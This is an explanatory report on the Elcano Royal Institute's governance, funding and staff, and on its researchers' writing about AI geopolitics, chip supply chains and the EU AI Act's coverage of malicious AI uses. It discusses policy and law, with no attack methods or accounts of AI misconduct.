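# The Elcano Royal Institute's work on technology and AI governance

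## What is the Elcano Royal Institute, and who does its work on technology?

The Elcano Royal Institute (Real Instituto Elcano) is a think tank in Madrid that studies international affairs from a Spanish and European point of view. It is named after Juan Sebastián Elcano, who brought home the first expedition to sail round the world. *Plan de Actuación 2026* (2026), the institute's work plan, describes it as a private foundation of general interest dating from 2001. The institute opened a Brussels office in 2016 to give Spanish ideas more weight in EU and NATO debates, according to its *Elcano in Brussels*. Most of its work concerns subjects such as Latin America, defence, energy and Spain's image abroad. It does less work on technology, most of it by a handful of people. They treat AI largely as a matter of power between states, and also write about the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, and Spain's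 digital policy.

Although private, the institute has close ties to the state. King Felipe VI is honorary president of its board of trustees. Real Instituto Elcano's annual report, *Memoria 2025* (2026), lists among the trustees the ministers of foreign affairs, defence, culture and economy, four former prime ministers, the mayor of Madrid and the governor of the Bank of Spain. The main opposition party can also propose a trustee. The ministry for digital transformation, which runs Spain's AI policy, has no seat, although the Bank's governor, José Luis Escrivá, headed that ministry until 2024. Most of the remaining seats belong to large companies. The board normally meets only twice a year, but it approves the work plan, the budget and the accounts, and appoints both the president and the director.

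The director is Charles Powell, a historian who joined the institute in 2001 and became director in 2012, according to Elcano Royal Institute's *Charles Powell*. José Juan Ruiz, an economist, became president in January 2021, and in June 2026 the trustees postponed choosing his successor until an extraordinary session in September, according to The Diplomat in Spain's *The Elcano Institute will appoint José Juan Ruiz's successor as president* (2026). Ruiz stayed on over the summer. He also sits on a council that advises the economy minister, according to Elcano Royal Institute's *José Juan Ruiz*.

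### Money and independence

The institute took in €5.65 million in 2025 and spent €5.92 million. The deficit of about €276,000 was nearly double the 2024 deficit. Half the spending went to research and the rest to management and shared costs. The institute reports that 77% of its income was private and 23% public.

| Source of income, 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a seat on the board | €3,896,614 | 69% |
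| Institutional trustees | €754,351 | 13% |
| Research projects | €498,392 | 9% |
| "Protector" partners | €262,501 | 5% |
| "Collaborating" partners | €234,376 | 4% |

Companies on the board supply more than two thirds of the Elcano Royal Institute's funding. The institute gives no figure for any individual company. Split evenly among the roughly 25 firms on the board in June 2026, their total would be about €155,000 each, but actual contributions may vary widely. Four of the firms are clearly technology companies: Amazon, IBM, the Spanish defence and IT group Indra, and the telecoms operator Telefónica. IBM has also provided a data-analysis tool that the institute used in calculating its index of countries' global presence.

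Companies mostly get access for their money. In 2025 the corporate programme had 46 member firms, and one of its private meetings was with Marcus Jadotte, a Google vice-president for public affairs, on cloud infrastructure and AI adoption. The institute also runs 18 private working groups, including one on technological change and another on cyber policy. According to Elcano Royal Institute's *Working Groups*, these meet under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and member companies can choose which groups to join, within limits set by their tier and interests. The same page carries an endorsement from Microsoft's director of regulation.

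Amazon and IBM both sell AI systems in the EU and so fall under the AI Act, and both have a vote on who directs an institute whose staff write about that Act. Spanish ministers have the same vote, and the staff write about Spanish policy too. None of this is evidence that a company has altered a paper. The mix of funders probably offers some protection, as the institute itself argues, since no single firm or ministry pays for everything. Its strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 aims for a budget of €7.5 to 8 million without heavy dependence on any one source. Income has barely changed since 2023, however, so the institute would need about €2 million more a year to reach that target.

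The institute lists independence first among its values, and in the annual report Ruiz calls protecting it the first obligation of the institute's governance. The website has a transparency section with the bylaws, the finances, a page on good practices and a whistleblower channel. The most concrete disclosure rule in the annual report concerns AI. Under a protocol the institute adopted in February 2026, every publication must state at which stages the author used AI, and how far. Researchers check their own work first, and then a committee on responsible AI use reviews it. The annual report sets out no equivalent rule on authors' outside jobs, or on telling readers when a funder has a stake in a paper's subject. Readers who want to know about either have to compare biographies and lists of trustees themselves.

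### A topic without a head

No one at Elcano holds the title of head of technology. In July 2026, the Elcano Royal Institute's *Experts* listed only one researcher as director of a subject programme, Gonzalo Escribano, for energy and climate. "Technology and economics" is one of ten topics on the institute's website.

The Elcano Royal Institute uses its *Technology and economics* heading loosely. One page of the listing has nine items from October 2025 to April 2026. Three are about immigrants in the Spanish labour market, one is about Argentina's stabilisation plan, and only two deal directly with AI or chips. The site labels one of those two, an analysis of the AI Act, "Future of Europe". Counting Elcano's technology papers by topic label would therefore include papers on other subjects and miss some that are about technology.

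The new strategic plan may change the structure, as it provides for ten new research programmes. The annual report names three of their subjects: global disorder, middle powers and the EU's strategic autonomy. The plan also has a chapter on technology, but it is about the institute's own use of AI and other tools.

### The researchers

For several years the institute's main author on the subject was Raquel Jorge Ricart, its analyst for technology and digital policy. She had earlier worked under contract at the foreign ministry, where she helped prepare Spain's National Strategy on Technology and Global Order, the country's first attempt at a foreign policy for technology. Elcano Royal Institute's *Raquel Jorge Ricart* lists 49 articles by her and now lists her as a non-resident fellow, meaning an outside contributor. Her other posts appear in CEPS's *Raquel Jorge Ricart*, a profile from the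 Brussels think tank where she is an associate research fellow. As of June 2025 she was also director for European affairs and head of the Brussels office at Adigital, the Spanish Association for the Digital Economy. This industry association has its Brussels office inside that of DigitalEurope, the sector's European federation. She has an unpaid seat until 2027 on the advisory council of CDTI, the public agency that finances innovation in Spain. Elcano's profile mentions neither CEPS nor Adigital.

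Darío García de Viedma is the fellow for technology and digital policy in Madrid. According to his institute profile, *Darío García de Viedma*, he came from the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University, and before that he helped to develop Citibeats, a company whose software searches public internet data for early signs of social unrest. His subjects include chip supply chains, digital sovereignty and open-source software. The institute says that it hired people for its technology work in 2025, and he is probably one of them, since his profile lists only four articles. Much of the institute's published work on technology is therefore by someone who now has a peripheral role there, and García de Viedma has published comparatively little with the institute.

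Other authors come to technology from related fields. Judith Arnal, an economist and senior fellow, sits on the board of the Bank of Spain, whose governor is an Elcano trustee. Miguel Otero-Iglesias, another senior fellow, works on political economy and on Europe's place between the United States and China. He was one of the lead editors of a January 2025 report on the US-China rivalry by a network of European think tanks. Andrés Ortega, a journalist and essayist, has written for the institute on technology and geopolitics. Paula Oliver Llorente, a research assistant as of July 2026, wrote the institute's February 2026 analysis of the AI Act and malicious uses of AI.

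The research staff is small enough for such overlaps to be normal. The annual report counts more than 50 researchers, including non-resident researchers and assistants, while the institute's *Our mission and values* puts the core at "more than forty people".

### What they publish, and where

The institute issued 326 publications in 2025, about three quarters of them in Spanish. They come in several formats, and the format is a good indication of how much research to expect.

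An expert comment (*comentario*) is a quick reaction to events that takes about ten minutes to read. Comments made up 39% of the year's output. Analyses, which the institute calls ARIs after the Spanish *Análisis del Real Instituto*, made up 51%. They argue a case, often end with recommendations, and usually take twenty minutes or more to read. Policy papers are longer and often have several authors. Elcano published about 18 in 2025, including a study of quantum technologies written with Tecnalia, a Spanish research foundation. Working papers are rarer. The annual report groups them with reports and other documents, which together made up 3% of output. An argument about AI published by Elcano is therefore most likely to be an essay by one or two people, drawing on public documents.

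Some of the work appears under the name of PromethEUs, a network of four southern European think tanks that concentrates on EU digital policy. The other members are the Institute for Competitiveness in Italy, the Foundation for Economic and Industrial Research in Greece and the Institute of Public Policy in Portugal. The network holds conferences and publishes joint papers to which each institute contributes. Jorge Ricart took part in three of its events in 2024, on topics including the single market and the digital priorities of the new EU term. García de Viedma's profile lists the 2025 conference, "Simplify to Compete", on rethinking EU digital regulation. The chapter on networks in Elcano's annual report does not include PromethEUs. A joint paper is weaker evidence than an ARI of what Elcano's own researchers think, and the same caution applies to anything Jorge Ricart writes for CEPS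 or Adigital.

### How the AI Act works

Much of this writing assumes that the reader knows the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets duties according to the risk of a use and also binds foreign companies that sell into the EU. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. It allows high-risk uses, for example in hiring, credit, policing or the safety parts of machines, only if the provider manages the risks, keeps technical documentation and makes human oversight possible. Lighter transparency duties require chatbots to disclose that they are machines and deepfakes to be labelled. Separate rules require providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products, to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The most capable of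 these models count as carrying systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations, and their providers must also test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the rest, and in Spain the main one is AESIA, the state agency for the supervision of AI. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, delayed parts of the Act, including the high-risk duties, and added a ban.

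## How do its researchers see the contest between states over AI?

Between 2020 and 2026, Elcano's researchers moved from asking how governments could write common rules for AI to asking which governments control the chips that AI runs on. Four papers show this change. Three were first published elsewhere, one through a forum attached to the G20 and two through PromethEUs. Only the latest, on the US-led chip alliance Pax Silica, was first published as an Elcano analysis.

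### Common standards

Andrés Ortega wrote the earliest of the four papers, *Managing the transition to a multi-stakeholder artificial intelligence governance* (2020), with María Belén Abdala and Julia Pomares of the Argentine think tank CIPPEC. They wrote it for Think20, a network of research institutes that advises the G20 group of large economies. "Multi-stakeholder" governance means that companies, engineers, academics and civil society help to write the rules alongside governments. The three feared that if each country regulated AI alone, people's rights would depend on where they lived, and governments competing for AI firms might neglect oversight.

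They propose that the G20 first convene experts to define words such as "fairness" and "security", which governments had endorsed without agreeing on what they meant, and to list the points in dispute. Existing bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization could then write technical standards to put the principles into practice. Public authorities would publish how their AI systems work, and developers would record who wrote which code, when and why. The standards could differ from place to place as long as the systems could work together.

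Such standards are voluntary, and the best part of the paper explains how they could still become binding. A national law can require compliance with a standard, and a World Trade Organization agreement obliges members to use international standards where these exist and suit the purpose. The paper is weakest on rivalry between states. Abdala, Ortega and Pomares acknowledge that whoever leads the writing of a standard gains leverage over everyone else, and that the United States and China had both made AI standards a priority. They answer that wider participation will build trust, but do not explain why a government that expects to win would agree to share control.

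They thought the G20 was the best place for this work, but it was the UN that launched the forum that most resembles their idea, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in September 2025. According to *Pedro Sánchez supports the UN's push for multilateral governance of Artificial Intelligence* (La Moncloa, 2025), a release from the Spanish prime minister's office, the UN had never before brought governments, scientists, companies and civil society together in this way.

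### Who was ahead in 2023

In *The geopolitics of Generative AI* (November 2023), Raquel Jorge Ricart and Pau Álvarez-Aragonés treat generative AI, which produces text, images or code, as a race and ask who is winning. They find that China led in patents, the United States in investment, and Europe in neither. A Spanish edition with footnotes, *La geopolítica de la Inteligencia Artificial Generativa* (Jorge Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés, 2024), followed five months later with the same measures and conclusion.

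| Measure | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top firms "using" generative AI, by market value | Microsoft ($2.44 trillion) and Alphabet ($1.72 trillion) lead | Alibaba ($242 billion) is seventh | No firm in the top 12 |
| AI patent applications | 1,416 (19.8%) | 4,636 (64.8%) | No share given |
| Venture capital for generative AI, 2019 to 2023 | $20 billion (89%) | $790 million for all of Asia (about 4%) | $1 billion (5%) |

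The ranking orders firms by market value, which is what their shares are worth, not by how much they use generative AI. Microsoft's value includes Windows, Office and a cloud business. A small company could run entirely on generative AI and never appear. OpenAI, which made the best-known product, was not ranked because it had no listed shares.

The patent figures cover AI in general, most of which was not generative, and come from at least two incompatible counts. The authors give no year for the 4,636 applications. They also report that China filed 29,853 in 2022, which was more than 40% of the world total but well below 64.8%. For Europe, they instead report that only four of the top 167 universities and public research institutes for patents are European. They rank one of the four 185th, presumably on a longer list that includes companies. The number of applications is also a poor guide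 to the number of inventions, and the authors themselves mention that China's patent office had drafted measures against agencies involved in fraudulent filings.

Venture capital is the best of the three measures because it concerns generative AI specifically and counts the same thing everywhere. However, the American figure is lopsided, since OpenAI alone received at least two fifths of the money. The paper also converts 100 million yuan to $138,287, when it was worth roughly $14 million, and the error remains in the Spanish edition.

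Jorge Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés expected Chinese companies to have trouble leading in generative AI, because Beijing controls what such systems may produce and because its crackdown on big technology firms, which began in 2020, might extend to AI developers. They also expected US export controls to leave those developers short of the graphics processors that large language models run on. Small firms with cheap open-source models might add to American innovation and help keep Chinese companies from taking the lead.

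Contrary to that forecast, Chinese firms now lead in open models, the area that the two authors expected to work against them. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model was about six months behind. Censorship and chip controls may still have slowed Chinese firms, which might otherwise have caught up completely. The two authors note that the content rules apply to services for the general public and exempt development work in research institutions, which may be one reason the rules did so little damage.

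The researchers advised the EU to discuss generative AI more deeply with trusted partner countries and agree common principles with them, so as to gain an early advantage in the foreign policy of technology. There was room for more discussion, since the EU had drafted a shared list of 65 AI terms with the United States, but its partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Singapore hardly touched on generative AI. But by the researchers' own figures, Europe's problem was a lack of capital and companies, and more dialogue would not supply either.

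### Economic security

The same paper introduced economic security, which soon became the main theme of the institute's writing on technology. This is the EU's policy of reducing any dependence on foreign suppliers that could be used against it. In 2023 the European Commission proposed a strategy to promote Europe's own industry, protect it against risks and partner with trusted countries. The risks include broken supply chains, attacks on infrastructure, leaks of technology and economic coercion by other states. A list of ten critical technologies followed, with AI second. Jorge Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés doubted that member states would apply the policy in the same way. The Netherlands had already acted on its own in joining the US controls on chip exports, and one government might treat generative AI as a security threat while another left it to the AI Act.

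Fourteen months later, in a paper that the Elcano Royal Institute published in January 2025, Jorge Ricart treated economic security as the organising idea of EU technology policy. She wrote that the EU had talked of sovereignty and "open strategic autonomy" since 2019, but with the new Commission it now talked of economic security. In her account, the EU had also put most of its effort into regulation and was now turning to industrial policy, in which governments use public money and other support to build up chosen industries.

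She draws largely on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, whose 176 proposals an Elcano Royal Institute team had analysed a month earlier. American developers produced 70% of foundational AI models, and three American companies held 65% of the European cloud market. Europe could not lead in most technologies, but it could keep a foothold in some, such as autonomous robotics, where it had about 22% of world activity. It would need partners for the rest, so she gives a large role to digital diplomacy, meaning foreign policy on technology, conducted through partnerships, standards and rules agreed with other countries. All 27 EU member states had endorsed a framework for it in July 2022.

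Events have mostly confirmed the direction she described. In June 2026 the European Commission put forward a package on semiconductors, AI, cloud computing and open source, which its *Strengthening Europe's tech sovereignty* (2026) presents as a way to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy. The Digital Omnibus also loosened regulation a little by delaying parts of the AI Act. She was less accurate about the means. In *Triple strategy for the revised technological policy of the European Union*, an article for the Spanish site Agenda Pública, Jorge Ricart (2024) expected the new term to bring implementation of existing measures and no new ones, but the June package includes proposals for a second Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act.

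The article also warns about funding. STEP, an EU platform for investment in strategic technologies, was proposed with €10 billion and ended up with €1.5 billion.

Jorge Ricart's most concrete proposal in 2025 was on chips. The EU already had agreements with Japan, South Korea, India and the United States, but these dealt mainly with research, skills and early warning of shortages. She wanted to use the budget of the 2023 Chips Act to move on to joint investment. She also wanted the AI Office to hire staff for technical projects with other countries and to build a network with foreign AI safety institutes. She argued that countries gain leadership through technical development more than through talks on regulation. This argument is reasonable, but she does not explain what the AI Office, whose main job is supervision, would contribute to developing the technology.

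In a single sentence on military AI, Jorge Ricart proposes that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, work for binding international agreements that guarantee meaningful human control over the critical functions of AI systems in defence. Jorge Ricart does not name a forum for the negotiations or the states that would have to sign. The Commission would also start from a weak position, because the AI Act exempts military systems and defence remains largely a matter for national governments.

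Much of the 2025 paper relies on US cooperation. Jorge Ricart wanted to expand the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum set up in 2021 where senior officials from both sides coordinated policy on chips, AI and export controls. She advised the EU to watch the US elections so that the council could continue its work as planned. But Donald Trump had already won when PromethEUs first published the text, on 9 December 2024, and was in office when Elcano reissued it. The council's sixth meeting, in Leuven in April 2024, was its last under Joe Biden. In Elcano's *Pax Silica*, published in January 2026, Darío García de Viedma does not include the council in his list of agreements through which the United States had been reorganising the chip trade.

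### Allies and clients

Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration on the supply chain for chips and AI, which the United States and its partners signed in Washington in December 2025. It creates no new policy. García de Viedma interprets it as a signal of how Washington intends to manage a supply chain in which almost everyone depends on someone else. American firms design the most advanced chips, and Taiwanese and South Korean firms make them. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the circuits, and China refines almost 90% of the world's rare earths. At more than 50 points in the chain, a single region controls over 65% of the market.

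He lists nine members: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Australia. Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD had guest status. In his account, the alliance divides the world into allies, which help build the supply chain and come first in a crisis, and clients, which may buy chips and AI services on American terms. A country that wants to be an ally has to loosen its ties with China, so middle powers can no longer keep an equal distance from the United States and China.

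Money matters as much as technology in this scheme, which is why it includes the Emirates, with their sovereign wealth funds, and Britain, where venture capital in 2025 equalled the combined total of France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. Mines are of little use without refineries, and García de Viedma thinks some dependence on China will last at least another decade whatever the allies build.

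García de Viedma says US policy leaves China with a "moving gap". In December 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, who until then could legally buy only a weaker version. Nvidia already had a newer generation on the market and another on the way, and sales of the older chip help pay for the next one, so China buys more but stays behind. He puts the lag at six to 18 months, down from a target of four to five years early in the Biden administration. He also sees the decision as a concession to Nvidia, which needs foreign revenue because its largest American customers are designing their own chips.

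García de Viedma's account of Nvidia's interests is persuasive, but later events have weakened his further claim that Washington no longer thinks it essential to slow its competitors down. He had noted that Chinese-owned data centres in Malaysia and Singapore gave China some access to advanced chips. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access" (November 2026). A lag in chips also does not translate directly into a lag in AI. Raschka measured a three-month lag for models, which is half of García de Viedma's lowest figure for chips.

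The list of members also soon went out of date. By June 2026 the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined, according to the *EU Policy Brief* (2026) from SEMI Europe, the chip industry's trade association. If so, the Netherlands was probably not yet a full member in January. The newcomers weaken his explanation of who gets in. He thought the alliance had left out India because it had no frontier capability at any critical stage of the chain, yet a commentary from LexisNexis soon described India as preparing to join. Greece is not a major chip power either, so political alignment seems to matter more than he allowed.

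### What Europe could do

García de Viedma blames the EU's early place on the margins partly on the United States' strategic preference for dealing with European countries one at a time, and partly on Europe's own divisions. The Chips Act aimed to double Europe's share of world production to 20% by 2030, but national governments did most of the spending and competed for the same factories. Germany offered Intel more than €10 billion for a plant that Intel then cancelled. Judith Arnal had the same worry. Her article for the Spanish competition authority's yearbook, *¿Debe la Unión Europea dar la batalla por el dominio*, describes a worldwide subsidy race that had spread to the member states.

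US officials gave another explanation. According to WITA, a Washington trade association, Under Secretary Jacob Helberg pointed in January 2026 to differences over how to approach software and AI, which a commentary on WITA's site links to the AI Act. García de Viedma leaves regulation out of his explanation. Regulation is very unlikely to have been decisive, since the EU was able to join within months with the AI Act still in force.

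He ends with two possible futures. If the best AI keeps requiring larger and more expensive models, one or two powers will dominate the chip industry. If progress slows and a good model is enough for most purposes, the advantage passes to whoever can make chips quickly and cheaply, which favours China and its neighbours. The evidence of 2026 suggests a mixture, since the best models are still improving and a downloadable Chinese model is three months behind. His advice, which would suit either future, is that Europe should build alliances of equals with great and middle powers and prepare for a generation of more modular and efficient chips.

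He does not set out a separate choice for Spain. He mentions it as one of several countries with their own chip plans, which are part of the fragmentation he criticises. Spain's programme has a target of €12 billion. His argument implies, though he does not say so, that Spain would do better to put its money and influence behind a common European policy.

In August 2025 the Elcano Royal Institute published his case for better governance of open-source software to protect European autonomy. In an analysis the institute published in April 2026, Ignacio Álvarez Peralta argues that the EU still has considerable economic leverage and should use it to deter pressure from other powers. Outside the institute, Bedia and Arnal (2026) recommend a European "third way" in AI in their report *Hacia una gobernanza global de la inteligencia artificial de propósito general*, written for the Pablo Iglesias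 Foundation with a subsidy from Spain's foreign ministry.

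## What do its researchers say about the EU AI Act?

*Risk without borders*, published on 17 February 2026, is the institute's most detailed work on the AI Act. It concludes that the Act leaves too many malicious uses of AI uncovered to serve as a model for other countries. The institute lists Paula Oliver Llorente as the paper's only author, and Judith Arnal was one of five people who commented on it. Arnal has published a different view outside Elcano, blaming inconsistent enforcement of EU rules more than the rules themselves.

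### Nine kinds of malicious use

The Act classifies AI by the risk of each use, whereas Oliver Llorente starts from intent. She defines malicious use as deliberately using AI to harm individuals, groups or society, and excludes accidents and attacks on AI systems themselves. She draws on incident reports, academic work and the publications of AI safety organisations to list nine kinds of malicious use, then looks for provisions in the Act that deal with each.

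| Malicious use | Coverage she finds | What the Act does about it, in her account |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | No direct coverage | General duties for models with systemic risk |
| AI agents deliberately given destructive goals | No direct coverage | The same duties, plus human oversight of high-risk systems |
| Autonomous weapons and military use | No direct coverage | Nothing, unless the system also has civilian uses |
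| Concentration of power | No direct coverage | Some limits on the state, none on companies |
| Disinformation and persuasion | Partial | Bans manipulative techniques and requires labels, but allows personalised persuasion |
| Fake and abusive content | Partial | Requires labels, but has no rule on sexual images made without consent |
| Fraud and scams | Partial | Requires disclosure, which may make impersonation harder |
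| Cyberattacks | Partial | Mainly protects AI systems from attack |
| State surveillance and oppression | Extensive | Bans social scoring, predictive policing and some biometric identification |

She thinks surveillance received the most attention because it was new and because authoritarian governments, notably China's, had shown what it could look like. She does not mention that the Act excludes AI used only for national security, which leaves out much of what intelligence services do, as well as weapons.

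The three grades rest on her own judgement. One category fits her definition badly, because a cloud company can become dominant by owning most of the computing power, without intending to harm anyone.

### Why the gaps exist

Oliver Llorente explains that much of this was deliberate. Fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons were illegal long before AI, and lawmakers did not want to regulate them twice. Other EU laws cover some of what the AI Act leaves out. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, addresses some kinds of persuasion, and the Digital Markets Act addresses the power of the largest digital companies. She accepts that dividing the rules among several laws makes sense inside the EU.

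She also criticises two limits that affect every category. One is that the Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. She concedes that monitoring them would require mass surveillance, but doubts that the threat of prosecution deters people much when AI makes an offence easier and more rewarding.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take "reasonably foreseeable misuse" into account when they manage risks. It defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", which adds little precision. Oliver Llorente expects companies to exploit the vagueness. She notes that OpenAI has argued in court that using ChatGPT for self-harm was misuse for which the company was not responsible.

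She also cites suicides and a murder that followed conversations with chatbots as evidence that labelling a chatbot as a machine does not stop it from influencing people. The cases suggest that labels are weak protection, but they are poor examples of malicious use as she defines it, because in most of them nobody set out to cause harm.

### What the systemic-risk rules cover

Oliver Llorente underrates what the Act does about the most capable models. She calls the systemic-risk duties generic, and the articles are broad, but recital 110 mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of control. The recitals form the Act's preamble, which guides how courts and regulators read it.

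The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks for every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code came out seven months before her analysis and is relevant to four of her nine categories, but she does not discuss it.

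Her finding still holds in part. The Code is voluntary, Meta refused to sign it, and it lets each company propose how much risk is acceptable. It defines "loss of control" as people no longer being able to direct or stop a model, which is not quite the same as someone deliberately releasing a destructive agent. The binding duties also apply only to the most capable general-purpose models, so they may not cover a specialised program for designing proteins. Oliver Llorente's definition of biological threats expressly includes drug-discovery AI used for harm. Biological weapons and destructive agents therefore belong in her middle group, where the Act covers part of the risk.

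When she wrote, nobody could yet fine a company for breaking the systemic-risk duties. The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### The ban on "nudification" apps

Oliver Llorente found that the Act did not mention intimate images made without consent or AI-generated child sexual abuse material. She also found that labels gave victims little protection because they are easy to get round. Lawmakers soon confirmed her findings.

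The European Parliament had noticed the problem before her analysis appeared, and announced in mid-January 2026 that it would seek a ban on apps that undress people in photographs, according to Eunews. The chatbot Grok had prompted investigations over sexualised deepfakes, many of women and minors, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the bill through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that people perceived a "lacuna in the law". Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a position that included the ban, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

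The ban became part of the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits systems intended to produce such material. It also prohibits systems that will foreseeably and repeatably produce it because the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse or filtering its output. The ban can therefore apply to general image generators as well as dedicated apps. For images of adults, it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented.

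Lawmakers used the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" again, but this time they explained that it includes attempts to get round the safeguards "without significant technical modification". They did not close the gap for personal use. A teenager who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photograph is probably outside the ban, which binds the app's provider. Any case against the teenager therefore depends on criminal law. A 2024 directive requires member states to make it a crime to create and publish sexually explicit deepfakes of people without their consent, but it gives them until June 2027.

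The AI Act's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU a day later, but one day is far too early to call the ban a failure.

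The European Commission began by asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It asked under the Digital Services Act, which supports Oliver Llorente's wider argument, because a country that copied only the AI Act would not have that power.

### Would other countries copy the Act?

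The Brussels Effect is the spread of EU rules abroad, either because companies apply them everywhere to keep access to the EU market or because governments copy them. Oliver Llorente writes almost entirely about governments. She argues that a government worried about AI safety will want a law that covers the worst risks, that the AI Act does so only in combination with other EU laws, and that few countries will adopt all of them. At one point she writes that the Act will have no global influence without better coverage, but she concludes that its influence will be limited.

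The argument works well for the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which have few close equivalents abroad. It is less convincing for fraud, hacking and biological weapons, which nearly every country already outlaws.

She also gives little evidence that governments choose a regulatory model by checking which risks it covers. She writes that India takes inspiration from the Act's risk-based approach, human oversight, data-protection standards and central authority. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places duties on "high-impact" AI much as the EU does on high-risk AI, but it bans no practices. Companies can still apply the EU Act's existing rules to their products worldwide, despite its gaps.

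Oliver Llorente acknowledges that governments will also ask whether the Act prevents harm and whether it holds back European industry. She does not try to answer either question, because the Act has not been in force long enough to answer the first, and she thinks the political climate since the Draghi report on competitiveness would bias any answer to the second.

### Her three proposals

Oliver Llorente gives EU policymakers three options. They could re-examine the Act against other lists that include risks such as companies neglecting safety in a race to release products. They could fill gaps through the periodic reviews that Article 112 requires, for instance by adding persuasive AI to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. They could also tell partner countries openly that the Act is not ready for export, and offer it as a starting point for discussion. This last proposal would take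 little effort and would be sensible even if only half her findings were right.

The proposal on Annex III is harder to carry out than she suggests. She recommends delegated acts, which let the Commission change details of a law without a full legislative procedure. But under Article 7 the Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of the eight areas already on the list, such as education, employment or democratic processes, and is at least as risky as the uses listed there. A persuasive system for schools might qualify, but a companion chatbot that manipulates lonely adults probably would not, and Parliament and the Council would have to create a new area for it. Delegated acts also cannot change the list of banned practices, which is why the nudification ban needed a full law.

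Oliver Llorente does not mention that Annex III already includes AI intended to influence how people vote. Adding to Annex III would also do little about malicious users, because high-risk status depends on the purpose the provider intends, so an ordinary chatbot does not become a high-risk system when someone uses it to write propaganda.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Delay is now a bigger problem than the length of the list. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, the Omnibus moved the high-risk duties back by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by 12 months for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. Until December 2027, the high-risk duties will not apply to AI built to sway voters. The human-oversight requirement, which Oliver Llorente counts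 as partial protection against destructive agents, will not apply before then either.

She criticised the Omnibus while it was still a proposal, and the final law meets some of her objections. The Commission had wanted to exempt some providers from registering systems that perform only narrow tasks in high-risk areas, but the European Parliament and Council kept the requirement and simplified the form. She also feared that looser rules on data would make disinformation and abusive content more effective. The adopted regulation lets more companies process sensitive personal data, but only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, so her fear looks exaggerated. Providers of generative systems already on the market got a short grace period, which ended on 2 December 2026, for marking their output as AI-generated (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

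Oliver Llorente saw no sign that Parliament or the Council was hurrying. They reached a political agreement on 7 May, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were originally due to begin.

### Arnal on enforcement

Judith Arnal's main complaint is about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) rather than the AI Act. In *AI at Risk in the EU*, Arnal (2025) argues that the way European authorities apply the GDPR holds AI back more than the rules do. The article appeared in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* and lists Elcano as one of her two affiliations, but it is not an Elcano publication.

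The GDPR matters for AI because developers need a legal basis to train models on personal data. They can ask for consent or rely on "legitimate interest", which means showing that they need the data and that people's rights do not outweigh that need. Arnal prefers legitimate interest because it puts the burden on the company, while consent puts it on users who may not understand what they are agreeing to. She sees a problem in the number of authorities that interpret these terms. She counts 27 national ones, 16 more for the German states and three in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, so one law could be read in 46 ways.

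Arnal's main example of inconsistency among data protection authorities is their response to Meta. In May 2024 the company told users that it would train its Llama models on their Facebook and Instagram posts unless they objected. The campaign group noyb complained to 11 authorities, and in June Meta paused the plan at the Irish regulator's request. Meta also paused it in Britain, which has kept much the same law, but announced in September that it would resume there. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's authorities, didn't issue an opinion until December, and it left each authority to judge individual cases. Arnal wants the board to have more resources and to issue specific decisions that national authorities must follow. She found the same inconsistency over the Chinese model DeepSeek, which Italy banned while France and Spain opened investigations.

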